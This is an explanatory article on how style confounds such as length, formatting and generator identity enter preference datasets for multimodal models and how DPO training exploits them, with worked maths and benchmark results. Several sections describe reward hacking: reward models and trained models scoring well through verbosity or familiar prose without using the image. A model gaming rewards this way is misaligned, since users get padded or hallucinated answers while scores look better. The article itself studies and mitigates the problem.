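# Removing style confounds from preference data for multimodal models

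## Preference pairs and what a style confound is

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, video or audio as input along with text. Most of the models discussed here answer in text about an image. Developers first pretrain a model on large collections of images and text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers to instructions. After both stages, a model can describe a photo fluently and still mention things that are not in it. A hallucination is anything in a response that the input does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them. The paper attributes hallucination to imitation training, which gives a model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid, so the model never learns where a reasonable guess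 turns into an invention.

Preference training addresses that gap. Developers collect several candidate responses to one input (an image and a prompt), from one model or several. A person or another model then judges which of two candidates is better. The two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", form a preference pair. Training on thousands of such pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current training practice, describes preference data more as a way to adjust which answers a model gives than as a way to teach it new kinds of input. It lists reducing hallucination as one of the central goals and describes a shift from human labels to AI-assisted ones.

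### How a model learns from pairs

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards sets the odds that one response wins:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $\succ$ means "wins against", and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

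A reward model is a neural network that computes $r$. Developers fit it to a set of pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's adjustable weights, $D$ is the set of pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning then trains the multimodal model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

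Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with that penalty has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

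$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute. But it depends only on the input, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the difference between their rewards. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

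In both formulas, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. So $h_w$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of the chosen response from its starting value, and $h_l$ does the same for the rejected one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much less complex and more stable to train than the reinforcement-learning approach, and *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it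 as widely used for multimodal models.

Both losses depend only on the difference between two scores. A property of the text that is the same in both responses and adds the same amount to each score cancels out. A property that differs between the responses can lower the loss even if it is unrelated to the image, because neither formula requires the score to depend on the image, which is only part of $x$.

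### Four planes

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs by making small edits to correct answers. They give an example of the kind of rejected answer they want to avoid. For a photo of four planes and the question of how many are visible, the chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." The rejected answer says there are seven planes, places them in the sky and adds that each one leaves a white trail. It is 18 words long, while the chosen answer is 8.

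A person reading this pair knows that the intended lesson is to count the planes, but the rule "prefer the shorter answer" fits equally well. One reward function might give 1 point for the right count and 0 for a wrong one, so the chosen answer leads by 1. Another might use neither the count nor the photo and subtract 0.1 points per word. It scores the chosen answer −0.8 and the rejected answer −1.8, so the chosen answer again leads by 1. Both functions give the correct label a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31, so this pair doesn't favour either one.

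A pair whose right answer is longer would distinguish the counting rule from the brevity rule. If the right answer had 18 words and the wrong one 8, the counting rule's loss would stay at 0.31, while the brevity rule's loss would rise to 1.31. Which rule a model learns therefore depends a lot on how many pairs like this the training set contains. Other rules besides brevity also fit the planes pair, such as "avoid the phrase *in the sky*".

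The content of a response is the set of claims it makes about the input. Style is what can change without changing those claims: wording, format, sentence order, and length that adds no claims. A style confound is a style difference that correlates systematically with the preference label, so style alone predicts which response is chosen.

### Random and systematic differences

The word "systematically" does most of the work in that definition. Yu and colleagues, in the RLHF-V paper, write the difference $Y$ between a preferred and an inferior response as a sum:

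$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

The first term, $Y_p$, is the behaviour people actually prefer, such as a correct count. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias that correlates with the label in the data but is unrelated to anyone's judgement; their example is a preferred response that uses certain words more often. $Y_n$ is the ordinary random variation in how the same thing is worded. They argue that $Y_n$ slows learning, because the model needs more pairs to find $Y_p$ through the noise, but does not bias what the model learns. Fitting $Y_s$ is worse, since it can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without the behaviour its developers wanted.

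No single pair shows whether a given difference belongs to $Y_s$ or $Y_n$. The chosen answer about the planes may be the shorter one by accident. Only the whole set can settle it. Imagine a reward function that has access to nothing except which answer is shorter. If the chosen answer is shorter in half of the pairs, the lead that minimises the loss is zero, and training leaves brevity alone. If the chosen answer is shorter in 70% of pairs, the best lead is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, in favour of the shorter answer. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help here; it just makes the estimate firmer. Chance imbalances do shrink, from around 5 percentage points in a set of 100 pairs to about half a point in a set of 10,000. (A real model has the content to go on as well, which can weaken the pull of length.)

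Real data sets range from nearly balanced to badly skewed. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models for text, checks its own training sets of 1,000 pairs each. In the medical set, the chosen responses average 221 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected ones 235, a gap of about 6%. In the control set, the chosen responses are 23% longer in tokens and contain more hedge words. An exclamation mark appears in 41% of the chosen responses and in none of the rejected ones. Picking the response with the exclamation mark, and guessing in the other pairs, would get about 70% of those labels right. Data from human judges can also be skewed, though perhaps only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports chosen responses that are about three words longer on average, in a set where length alone could not distinguish chosen from rejected responses.

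### Where style ends

Calling the planes pair a case of "length" was a bit too simple, because the rejected answer's mention of white trails is also a claim about the photo. If the trails are there, the rejected answer contains a true detail that the chosen one lacks, and a model that learns brevity from this pair also learns to leave such details out.

Work on text-only reward models tends to define style biases in one of two ways. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses quantities a program can measure, such as the number of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. This is easy to reproduce, but a character count doesn't distinguish padding from information. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of response quality, and defines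 hedging bias similarly. This is closer to what people mean by bias, but it requires judging quality first.

The disagreement is sharpest over length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but its limitations section questions whether human preference is truly independent of length. People often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that lends this doubt some support. Two methods for removing length bias weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Suppressing the effect of length on every prompt therefore also removes some of what people want.

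The opposite error seems at least as common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. These results are compatible because people value some detail, and models trained on their choices can greatly overvalue it.

A similar dispute arose earlier in image captioning. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out that captions are summaries, so nobody expects them to list every object. They cite a captioning contest whose human judges cared more about correctness than specificity, and a study in which visually impaired users disagreed about whether they wanted coverage or correctness. Detail is therefore part of a caption's content, and how much is useful depends on the reader.

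Layout raises a different difficulty, because some formatting may be part of the task. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that, in text data, the markers it measured appear inconsistently across completions, so they reflect which model wrote the response rather than whether the response complied with the task. This argument is reasonable for prompts that leave the format open, but it is weaker when the user asked for a list and only one of the two responses supplied it.

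Hedging can be a matter of content or style. "There are probably four planes" makes a weaker claim than "There are four planes", and it is the better answer if a cloud hides part of the formation. Starting every sentence with "It appears that" adds almost nothing to the claims.

As a working test, a property is style if it can change while the claims stay the same. Rewording a sentence as "The image shows four planes" changes only style, because the claim is the same. Deleting the mention of the white trails removes a claim, so it changes more than style. Turning a paragraph into bullets is normally a style change. The test doesn't determine whether people value the property, and readers may well like bullets. For pairs whose label is supposed to reflect fit with the image, that preference hardly matters, because if an attractive layout predicts the label, a model can still get the label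 right without the image. For pairs about general helpfulness, removing a layout that readers like is a real loss.

### Measuring hallucination

Experiments on style confounds need to measure whether a model has become more faithful to images. Several use CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects a caption names with the objects in the photo, for 80 object types in COCO, a large annotated collection. One version gives the share of object mentions that are false, and the other gives the share of sentences with at least one false object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses both.

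Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. In the version that Yu and colleagues set up for RLHF-V, a model describes 300 COCO photos in answer to eight different prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each description. The benchmark yields two percentages, and lower is better for both:

- The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false object, out of all responses that name any COCO object.
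- The mention-level rate is the share of all COCO object mentions that are false.

If ten descriptions name five objects each, and four of them include one false object, the response-level rate is 40% and the mention-level rate is 8%. In the tests by Yu and colleagues for RLAIF-V, LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, had a response-level rate of 54.5% and a mention-level rate of 27.8%. The benchmark doesn't catch wrong counts, so a description of seven planes passes even if the photo shows four. RLAIF-V also states that hallucination of common objects was already "mostly eliminated" in 2024, which makes a low score less informative for newer models.

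*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of error, with 1,004 images annotated for objects, their attributes (including number) and contacts between them. It gives free descriptions four scores. CHAIR is the share of object mentions that are false, averaged over responses, and Hal is the share of responses with any false object. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. Cog is the share of mentions that match a list of absent objects that annotators thought a model was likely to hallucinate. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports all four scores for five open models.

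The other half of AMBER consists of yes/no questions, such as whether there are seven planes in the image. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "no" answers that are right, with recall, the share of questions whose true answer is "no" that the model gets right. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets a low F1. The early model mPLUG-Owl had a precision of 92.8% but a recall of 10.5%, for an F1 of 18.9. Yu and colleagues report only accuracy and F1 from AMBER, 73.5 and 77.7 for LLaVA 1.5 7B. Wang and colleagues had measured 72.0 and 74.7 for LLaVA 1.5, so small gaps between papers mean little.

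Hallucination rates in descriptions also depend on length, because a text that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name a false one. LRV's developers held down hallucination by limiting response length. In the RLHF-V tests, its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 32.3%, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA. But human annotators who looked for errors of every type on a mixed set of questions found hallucinations in 82.9% of LRV's responses, the worst result of nine models. LRV also scored lowest for informativeness. It differs from the other models in more than length, so these results are at most suggestive. Still, a model that has learned from its preference pairs to favor shorter responses could improve on Object HalBench without using the image any better. AMBER's Cover score is a partial check because it falls when a description leaves objects out.

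## How style confounds enter a pair set and how training exploits them

A person writing one preference pair by hand can easily match the length and wording of the two answers, but large pair sets come from pipelines with tens of thousands of prompts and several sources of text. A style difference becomes systematic when a step in the pipeline treats the answers that end up chosen differently from those that end up rejected. This can happen when developers collect or rewrite the candidate answers, and again when a judge picks between them.

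### Candidates from a fixed pool of models

An easy way to get candidates of different quality is to ask several models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for about 30,000 prompts in *MM-RLHF*. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two large open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B, for images, and three models for video. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked the answers over two months. Any two answers with different ranks became a training pair, which produced over 120,000 pairs.

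In *DT2IT-MRM*, a paper on training multimodal reward models, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that when a preference set draws its responses from a fixed pool of models, the chosen responses often come from the stronger ones. A reward model could then learn to recognise how those models write instead of whether the answer is right. The MM-RLHF paper confirms that its responses come from a fixed pool, but that alone doesn't create a confound. The objection depends on how unequal the models are, because if each model won half of its comparisons, authorship would not predict which response was chosen.

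The 12 models that supplied answers for *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) scored very unequally. At least four of them, picked at random, answered each of 82,400 instructions. GPT-4V graded every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the answer with the higher average was preferred in each pair. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models, and its own answers averaged 4.70. The runner-up, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 3.95, and the weakest model averaged 2.35. If the sampling was even, GPT-4V wrote one of the two answers in about a sixth of the pairs, and given its lead, it probably won most of them. The other models' averages span 1.6 points, so knowing which model wrote each answer also helps predict the winner in many of the remaining pairs. The ranking doesn't simply follow model size, since LLaVA-1.5-13B scored almost a point below LLaVA-1.5-7B.

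This route leaves generator identity as a cue. The model gets no generator labels in training, but each generator has habits of opening, layout and phrasing that identify it. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V graded its own responses, so part of its lead may reflect a bias toward its own style, and the scores don't distinguish that bias from better answers.

### One model writes every rejected answer

In a mixed pool, the weaker models still win sometimes. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a design that prevents this in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. To build pairs for their reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, they started with fine-tuning data in which every prompt already had a reference answer, then used their own model, IXC-2.5, to generate several more answers per prompt. For general questions and text-rich images such as charts, GPT-4o compared these answers with the reference, and the ones it judged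 worse became the rejected answers. So the chosen answer is always the reference, and the rejected answer always comes from IXC-2.5.

The DT2IT-MRM paper criticises these two subsets for text style bias, and Zang and colleagues' description of them confirms the facts behind the criticism. Generator identity gives the right label in every pair, so a reward model that can recognise IXC-2.5's prose can label the pairs correctly without using the chart. If the cue were right in only 70% of pairs, the loss would be lowest at some finite reward lead, but because it is always right, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

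The maths and instruction-following parts of the training data dilute the problem. There, programs checked the generated answers against known solutions, and correctness decided the label. But the mix also contains public sets, including VLFeedback, which brings in the authorship cue from its pool of 12 models. Such reuse is common. For example, the 2026 training set by Zhang and colleagues includes both VLFeedback and MM-RLHF, after a round of cleaning.

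### Answers that someone wrote or edited

A prompt yields no useful pair when all its candidate answers are bad or all are good. When all were bad, the MM-RLHF annotators supplied a correct answer as the chosen one. When all were good, they created a rejected answer by adding an error, either a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or false information in a longer text.

Both fixes are reasonable ways to get a clear difference in content, but they also pair text that a person wrote or edited with unedited model output. The human text is the chosen response in the first case and the rejected one in the second. The strength of this confound depends on how differently people and models write. The difference may have been large in this project, because the annotators' written reasons for their scores were so concise that Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them before training a reward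 model on them. If the hand-written answers were equally terse, brevity and phrasing would both identify the chosen response in those pairs.

Editing by a model leaves similar traces. In POVID, for instance, GPT-4V edits an existing answer to produce the rejected one, and in HA-DPO, GPT-4 corrects descriptions that contain hallucinations. The DT2IT-MRM paper argues that reward models trained on injected errors learn the pattern that separates edited from original text, and so generalise poorly. Besides changing the phrasing, editing leaves a cue that a human reader wouldn't notice. A language model assigns high probability to sentences like its own, while words that an outside editor inserts into a sentence tend to be less probable. If only the rejected side was edited, low probability under the model in training becomes a sign of a bad answer.

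Pairing answers from different models is hard to avoid completely. In the pipeline Zhang and colleagues designed to remove style bias, one randomly picked model normally writes all the candidates for a prompt. If all of them score badly, a proprietary model writes a better one using the reference answer. The pipeline rotates among several proprietary models so that the preferred answers don't all share one style. But the added answer is still meant to be the preferred one, and it comes from a different model than the answers it is compared with.

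### Labellers who favour length and polish

Even perfectly matched candidates can end up as a confounded set if the judge prefers a particular style. Li and colleagues list as a limitation of VLFeedback that GPT-4V may favour verbose but inaccurate responses. In their example, the question is what the main objects in a photo of a barn are. One answer has over 200 words. It describes the photo as black and white, mentions tags on the cows' ears, and calls the scene rather dull. The other answer has 17 words and says that there are a cow and a calf in a barn.

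GPT-4V detected that the photo wasn't black and white, but still gave the long answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. It gave the short answer 1 for both because it found no calf. Both answers got full marks for ethics, so the averages were 4.0 and 2.3, and the long answer became the chosen one. All the human annotators who checked this pair thought the long answer was badly written and contained hallucinations, including the ear tags.

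On 200 random comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other, which is decent evidence that most of its labels are reasonable. Theremaining 24% could still lean towards long answers, and people who like detail could share the bias. The grading instructions may add to it. Under its guidelines, GPT-4V grades helpfulness partly on whether a response offers "additional context", and Li and colleagues suspect that perceived helpfulness influenced the faithfulness grades, since the two have similar distributions. In MM-RLHF, the human annotators' scale reserves the top faithfulness grade for responses with useful additional details. Useful details are content, so rewarding them isn't strictly a style confound, but it makes length a good predictor of the label.

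A judge that can't verify the content of an answer has little to go on except the style. The DT2IT-MRM paper makes the related criticism that the proprietary judge in VLFeedback and IXC-2.5-Reward gets no reference answer, so its verdict is unreliable whenever it couldn't have answered the question itself. This holds for VLFeedback, where GPT-4V received only the image, the instruction and the responses. The criticism fits the general and text-rich parts of IXC-2.5-Reward less well, because GPT-4o compared each output in those parts with the reference answer.

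The MM-RLHF project also measured how often GPT-4o agrees with human rankings. GPT-4o picked the same winner as humans in 95% of pairs on questions with long answers, but in only 56% on questions with short answers, barely above chance. Short answers leave less room for style, so a judge that relies on style would do worse on them. But the test has only 170 pairs over five categories, and the short-answer questions may have been visually harder.

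### What DPO does with the cue

Wadhawan and colleagues write the DPO loss in a form that makes the role of style easier to follow. Regrouping the four log-probabilities in the loss gives two gaps, one for the model in training and one for the reference model:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

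$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Each gap measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one. The reference gap never changes, so training can lower the loss only by widening $\Delta_\theta$. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

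The bracket sets the direction of the update, and the factor with $\sigma$ is a single number that sets its strength. This factor starts at one half, when both gaps are equal, and shrinks towards zero as the first gap outgrows the second.

Nothing in the bracket distinguishes content from style. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

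where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. So the update is a sum of pushes as well, one per token. Where the two responses begin with the same words, the pushes cancel exactly. Later matching words cancel only roughly, because the words before them differ.

If a pair differs in twenty style tokens and one content word, such as "four" against "seven", and all twenty-one differences push the model about equally, the content word supplies around 5% of the total push. The imbalance grows across the whole set because a systematic style difference recurs from pair to pair, so its pushes add up in the same direction, while the content word is a number in one pair and a colour in the next.

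The strength factor makes this worse by weakening the training signal for counting as the model learns style. Suppose training widens the gap by 2 on each of the twenty style tokens, for a total of 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the starting value in the MM-RLHF runs, the term inside $\sigma$ reaches 4, and the strength falls from 0.5 to 0.018. The factor applies to the whole pair, so the push on "four" against "seven" is about 28 times weaker than at the start, even if the model still can't count the planes.

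This arithmetic assumes that every token gets an equal push, but the direct push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability. A token with 99% probability gets almost no push, and one with 1% gets nearly the full push. A content error to which the model assigns a very low probability can therefore contribute more than one part in twenty-one of the total push. Text from an outside editor is such a strong cue for the same reason, since it contains more improbable tokens and each gets a nearly full push. A large reference gap doesn't help a pair at the start, because $\Delta_\theta$ starts equal to that gap, but the improbable tokens let the model widen $\Delta_\theta$ quickly.

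Some recipes may amplify the effect. In the MM-RLHF runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed $\beta$ with one that grows with the reward model's lead for the chosen response:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is that lead, $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ is the starting value, and $w$ and $k$ control how far and how fast $\beta$ rises. The aim is to learn more from pairs with a clear winner. At the start of training the gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so these pairs produce larger gradients. If the reward model has learned to recognise the stronger generators, some of the large leads will reflect style, and DPO will give those pairs extra weight.

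### Why images make the problem sharper

Imagine a trained model that differs from the reference model only in its taste for some property of the text, with $s(y)$ as the amount of that property in response $y$ and $\lambda$ as the strength of the taste:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Putting this into the two gaps leaves

$$\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\lambda\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

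and the image has dropped out. With $s$ as minus the number of words, the planes pair gives $10\beta\lambda$, so under DPO too a stronger taste for brevity lowers the loss whatever the photo shows.

Text-only models can learn this shortcut too, but in a text task the evidence and the answer are both text, and the same network processes them. In a multimodal model, the evidence comes through a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into inputs for the language model. Developers often freeze this encoder during preference training. MM-RLHF froze it for stability. Zang and colleagues froze both the encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model.

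Training can still teach the language model to rely more on the visual information it receives, which may be enough for a given pair, but it can't make a frozen encoder pass on a detail that the encoder discards. If the encoder blurs two of the four planes into one, wording is almost the only thing the model can use to lower the training loss. Finding out whether a particular model has stopped using the image takes a separate test with the image removed.

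### What trained models have picked up

Li and colleagues discarded GPT-4V's grades and built two crude pair sets from the VLFeedback answers. The longest answer always won in one set, and GPT-4V's answer always won in the other. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, on each set with DPO. In both runs the reward margin between chosen and rejected answers kept growing, and the paper describes the models as converging on the rule behind the labels. DPO will evidently learn to favor longer answers or a particular model's answers if the labels depend on nothing else.

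Training with either rule lowered the models' score on the perception half of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images. The score fell from 1439 to 1334 with the length rule and to 1210 with the authorship rule, while training on the actual grades raised it to 1540. Li and colleagues attribute much of the drop with the authorship rule to detailed answers that ignored the requested format, which is what a model would produce after learning to sound like GPT-4V.

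A yes/no benchmark can't reward long answers, so a model that has learned to write them can still get a low score. It therefore seems too optimistic to conclude, as they do from the length rule's poor results, that earning reward through long answers may not be common in multimodal models.

Where the test does reward length, the results look different. Zang and colleagues normally removed pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. They compared two chat models, trained by reinforcement learning with reward models that had or hadn't been through this filter:

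| | With length filter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer on WildVision (tokens) | 274 | 361 |
| WildVision | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| MIA | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| MM-MT | 5.70 | 5.86 |
| MM-Vet v2 | 54.8 | 56.6 |

Without the filter, answers grew by 32% and all four benchmark scores went up. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to judge models' bias towards long responses, even when the extra details are unnecessary, and they kept the filter for users' sake. Some of the extra text may well be useful, and the filter also changes which prompts stay in the training set. Still, this is the most direct evidence from a 2025 multimodal system that a length imbalance in the pairs can pass through the reward model into the answers users get.

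The filter dealt only with length, and the reward model stayed sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, a text-only test, IXC-2.5-Reward picked the correct answer in 87.5% of easy comparisons, where the correct answer is also more elaborate in style. Its accuracy was 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing, in hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. Six text-only reward models tested alongside it scored between 37.7% and 56.1% on the hard comparisons, so the weakness isn't specific to training on pairs with a single author on the rejected side.

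Wadhawan and colleagues report that a model trained with DPO on POVID soon ranked almost all of its training pairs correctly. They interpret this as a sign that the model was relying on length and style.

The MM-RLHF results are harder to interpret. Training on the full set raised the open model LLaVA-OV-7B's win rate on WildVision from 15.2% to 37.2%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Hallucination changed much less, with the share of false object mentions falling from 8.5% to 7.7%. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, GPT-4o's average rating of the answers rose from 3.22 to 4.08, while the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. These results fit either a model that had mainly learned to write like the winners in its pool or one that had become more informative at the same error rate.

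## Sampling both responses from the same model

Many style confounds arise because the winning and losing answers come from different writers. The simplest remedy is to have one model write both. Yu and colleagues adopted this rule for RLAIF-V in 2024 and called it the deconfounded strategy. Developers still use it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers text-only models, describes building preference pairs from four answers per prompt, all written by the model being trained.

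### Changing only the seed

A language model writes by picking one token after another at random, with odds that it computes from the input and the text so far. The random seed determines how those picks turn out. RLAIF-V uses this to get different answers under identical conditions:

1. Fix the image, the prompt and the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.
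2. Draw $n$ candidate responses, changing only the seed.
3. Have a labeller model count the false claims in each candidate.
4. Pair candidates with different counts, with the more accurate one as the chosen response, and keep at most two random pairs per prompt.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to the first step with the updated model and a new batch of prompts.

LLaVA 1.5 7B went through four such rounds, with 4,000 prompts in each. Sampling new pairs each round matters because training changes how the model writes, so pairs from the original model would gradually stop resembling the current model's answers.

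The benefit for style follows from basic probability. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent draws for the same input $x$, and let $s(y)$ be any style feature of a response, such as its word count or its number of bullet points. Both draws come from one distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[s(y_1) \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[s(y_2) \mid x]$$

When both responses are sampled from the same model, the first is exactly as likely to be ten words longer than the second as ten words shorter. The same symmetry holds for every feature, including those nobody has thought to measure. This is the main advantage over filtering for length or bullet points one at a time. The generator's identity can't confound the comparison, since it is the same for both responses in every pair.

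The two texts in a given pair can still differ. For the photo of four planes, the same model may generate an 8-word answer with one seed and an 18-word answer with another, or a list once and a paragraph the next time. These differences are part of $Y_n$, the random variation that only slows learning.

The guarantee also ends when the labels arrive. If $S(y)$ is the judge's score and ties are discarded, the average style gap between chosen and rejected responses is

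$$\mathbb{E}[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(y_1) - s(y_2)) \cdot \text{sign}(S(y_1) - S(y_2))\big]$$

The average difference in a feature between chosen and rejected answers is zero if the score is unrelated to that feature among samples for the same input. A score that counts false claims is related to length, because a longer answer has more claims that could be false, so the chosen answers would tend to be shorter. Yu and colleagues drop pairs with a very short chosen answer until the average difference in length is less than one word. Sampling both answers from the same model removes the confounds that come from authorship, but a judge can still introduce others.

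### Putting human answers on the chosen side

To measure the effect of sampling, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three sets of answer pairs. All three used the prompts from RLHF-V, a data set in which people corrected false statements in models' answers. In the first set, both answers were samples. In the second, they replaced the chosen samples with the human-corrected answers and kept the rejected samples. The third was the original RLHF-V set, which pairs each corrected answer with its uncorrected version. The table also includes the untrained model for comparison.

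| Training pairs | Object HalBench, response level (lower is better) | Object HalBench, mention level (lower is better) | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Both answers sampled | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Human answers as chosen, samples as rejected | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3 | 83.0 |
| Original RLHF-V pairs | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4 | 84.6 |

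The sampled pairs did best on all four measures. Swapping in the human answers multiplied the response-level hallucination rate by about 2.5 and returned AMBER accuracy to the untrained model's level.

This result is surprising because Yu and colleagues report that the swap raised both the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the responses. In text-only experiments, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones. Based on that finding, the second set should have beaten the first.

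Yu and colleagues hypothesise that the human answers added "non-robust shallow patterns" to the training data. This is sensible because in every pair of the second set, the rejected answer comes from LLaVA 1.5 7B and the chosen one doesn't, so a model could get all the labels right by recognising its own prose.

The original RLHF-V pairs are harder to fit into this account. Their chosen answers are corrected versions of the rejected ones, so the two share most of their wording. If matched style were all that mattered, this set should have done much better than the swapped one, but it did slightly worse on Object HalBench and somewhat better on AMBER.

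Yu and colleagues offer another explanation for this set. In their supplementary material, they report that none of the responses in the RLHF-V data came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin wrote 38.7% of them, the older LLaVA 1.0 wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest. Models differ in what they hallucinate about. On MMHal-Bench, the detailed hallucination scores of Muffin and LLaVA 1.0 correlate negatively with those of LLaVA 1.5 7B, which suggests that many of the human corrections fix errors that LLaVA 1.5 7B rarely makes. Correlations from such a small benchmark are uncertain, but the explanation is plausible.

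This second explanation also applies to the swapped set, because its chosen answers are the same human-corrected texts, which started out as answers from other models. The swap therefore gave the chosen side a different style and also replaced text that LLaVA 1.5 7B would plausibly write with text that it probably wouldn't. It may also have upset the length balance. The gap between 10.1% and 25.7% measures the combined effect of these changes.

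### Style or distance from the model

A response sampled from the model in training is called on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction explains most of the differences between methods for reducing hallucination. They define the term slightly differently, counting a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability.

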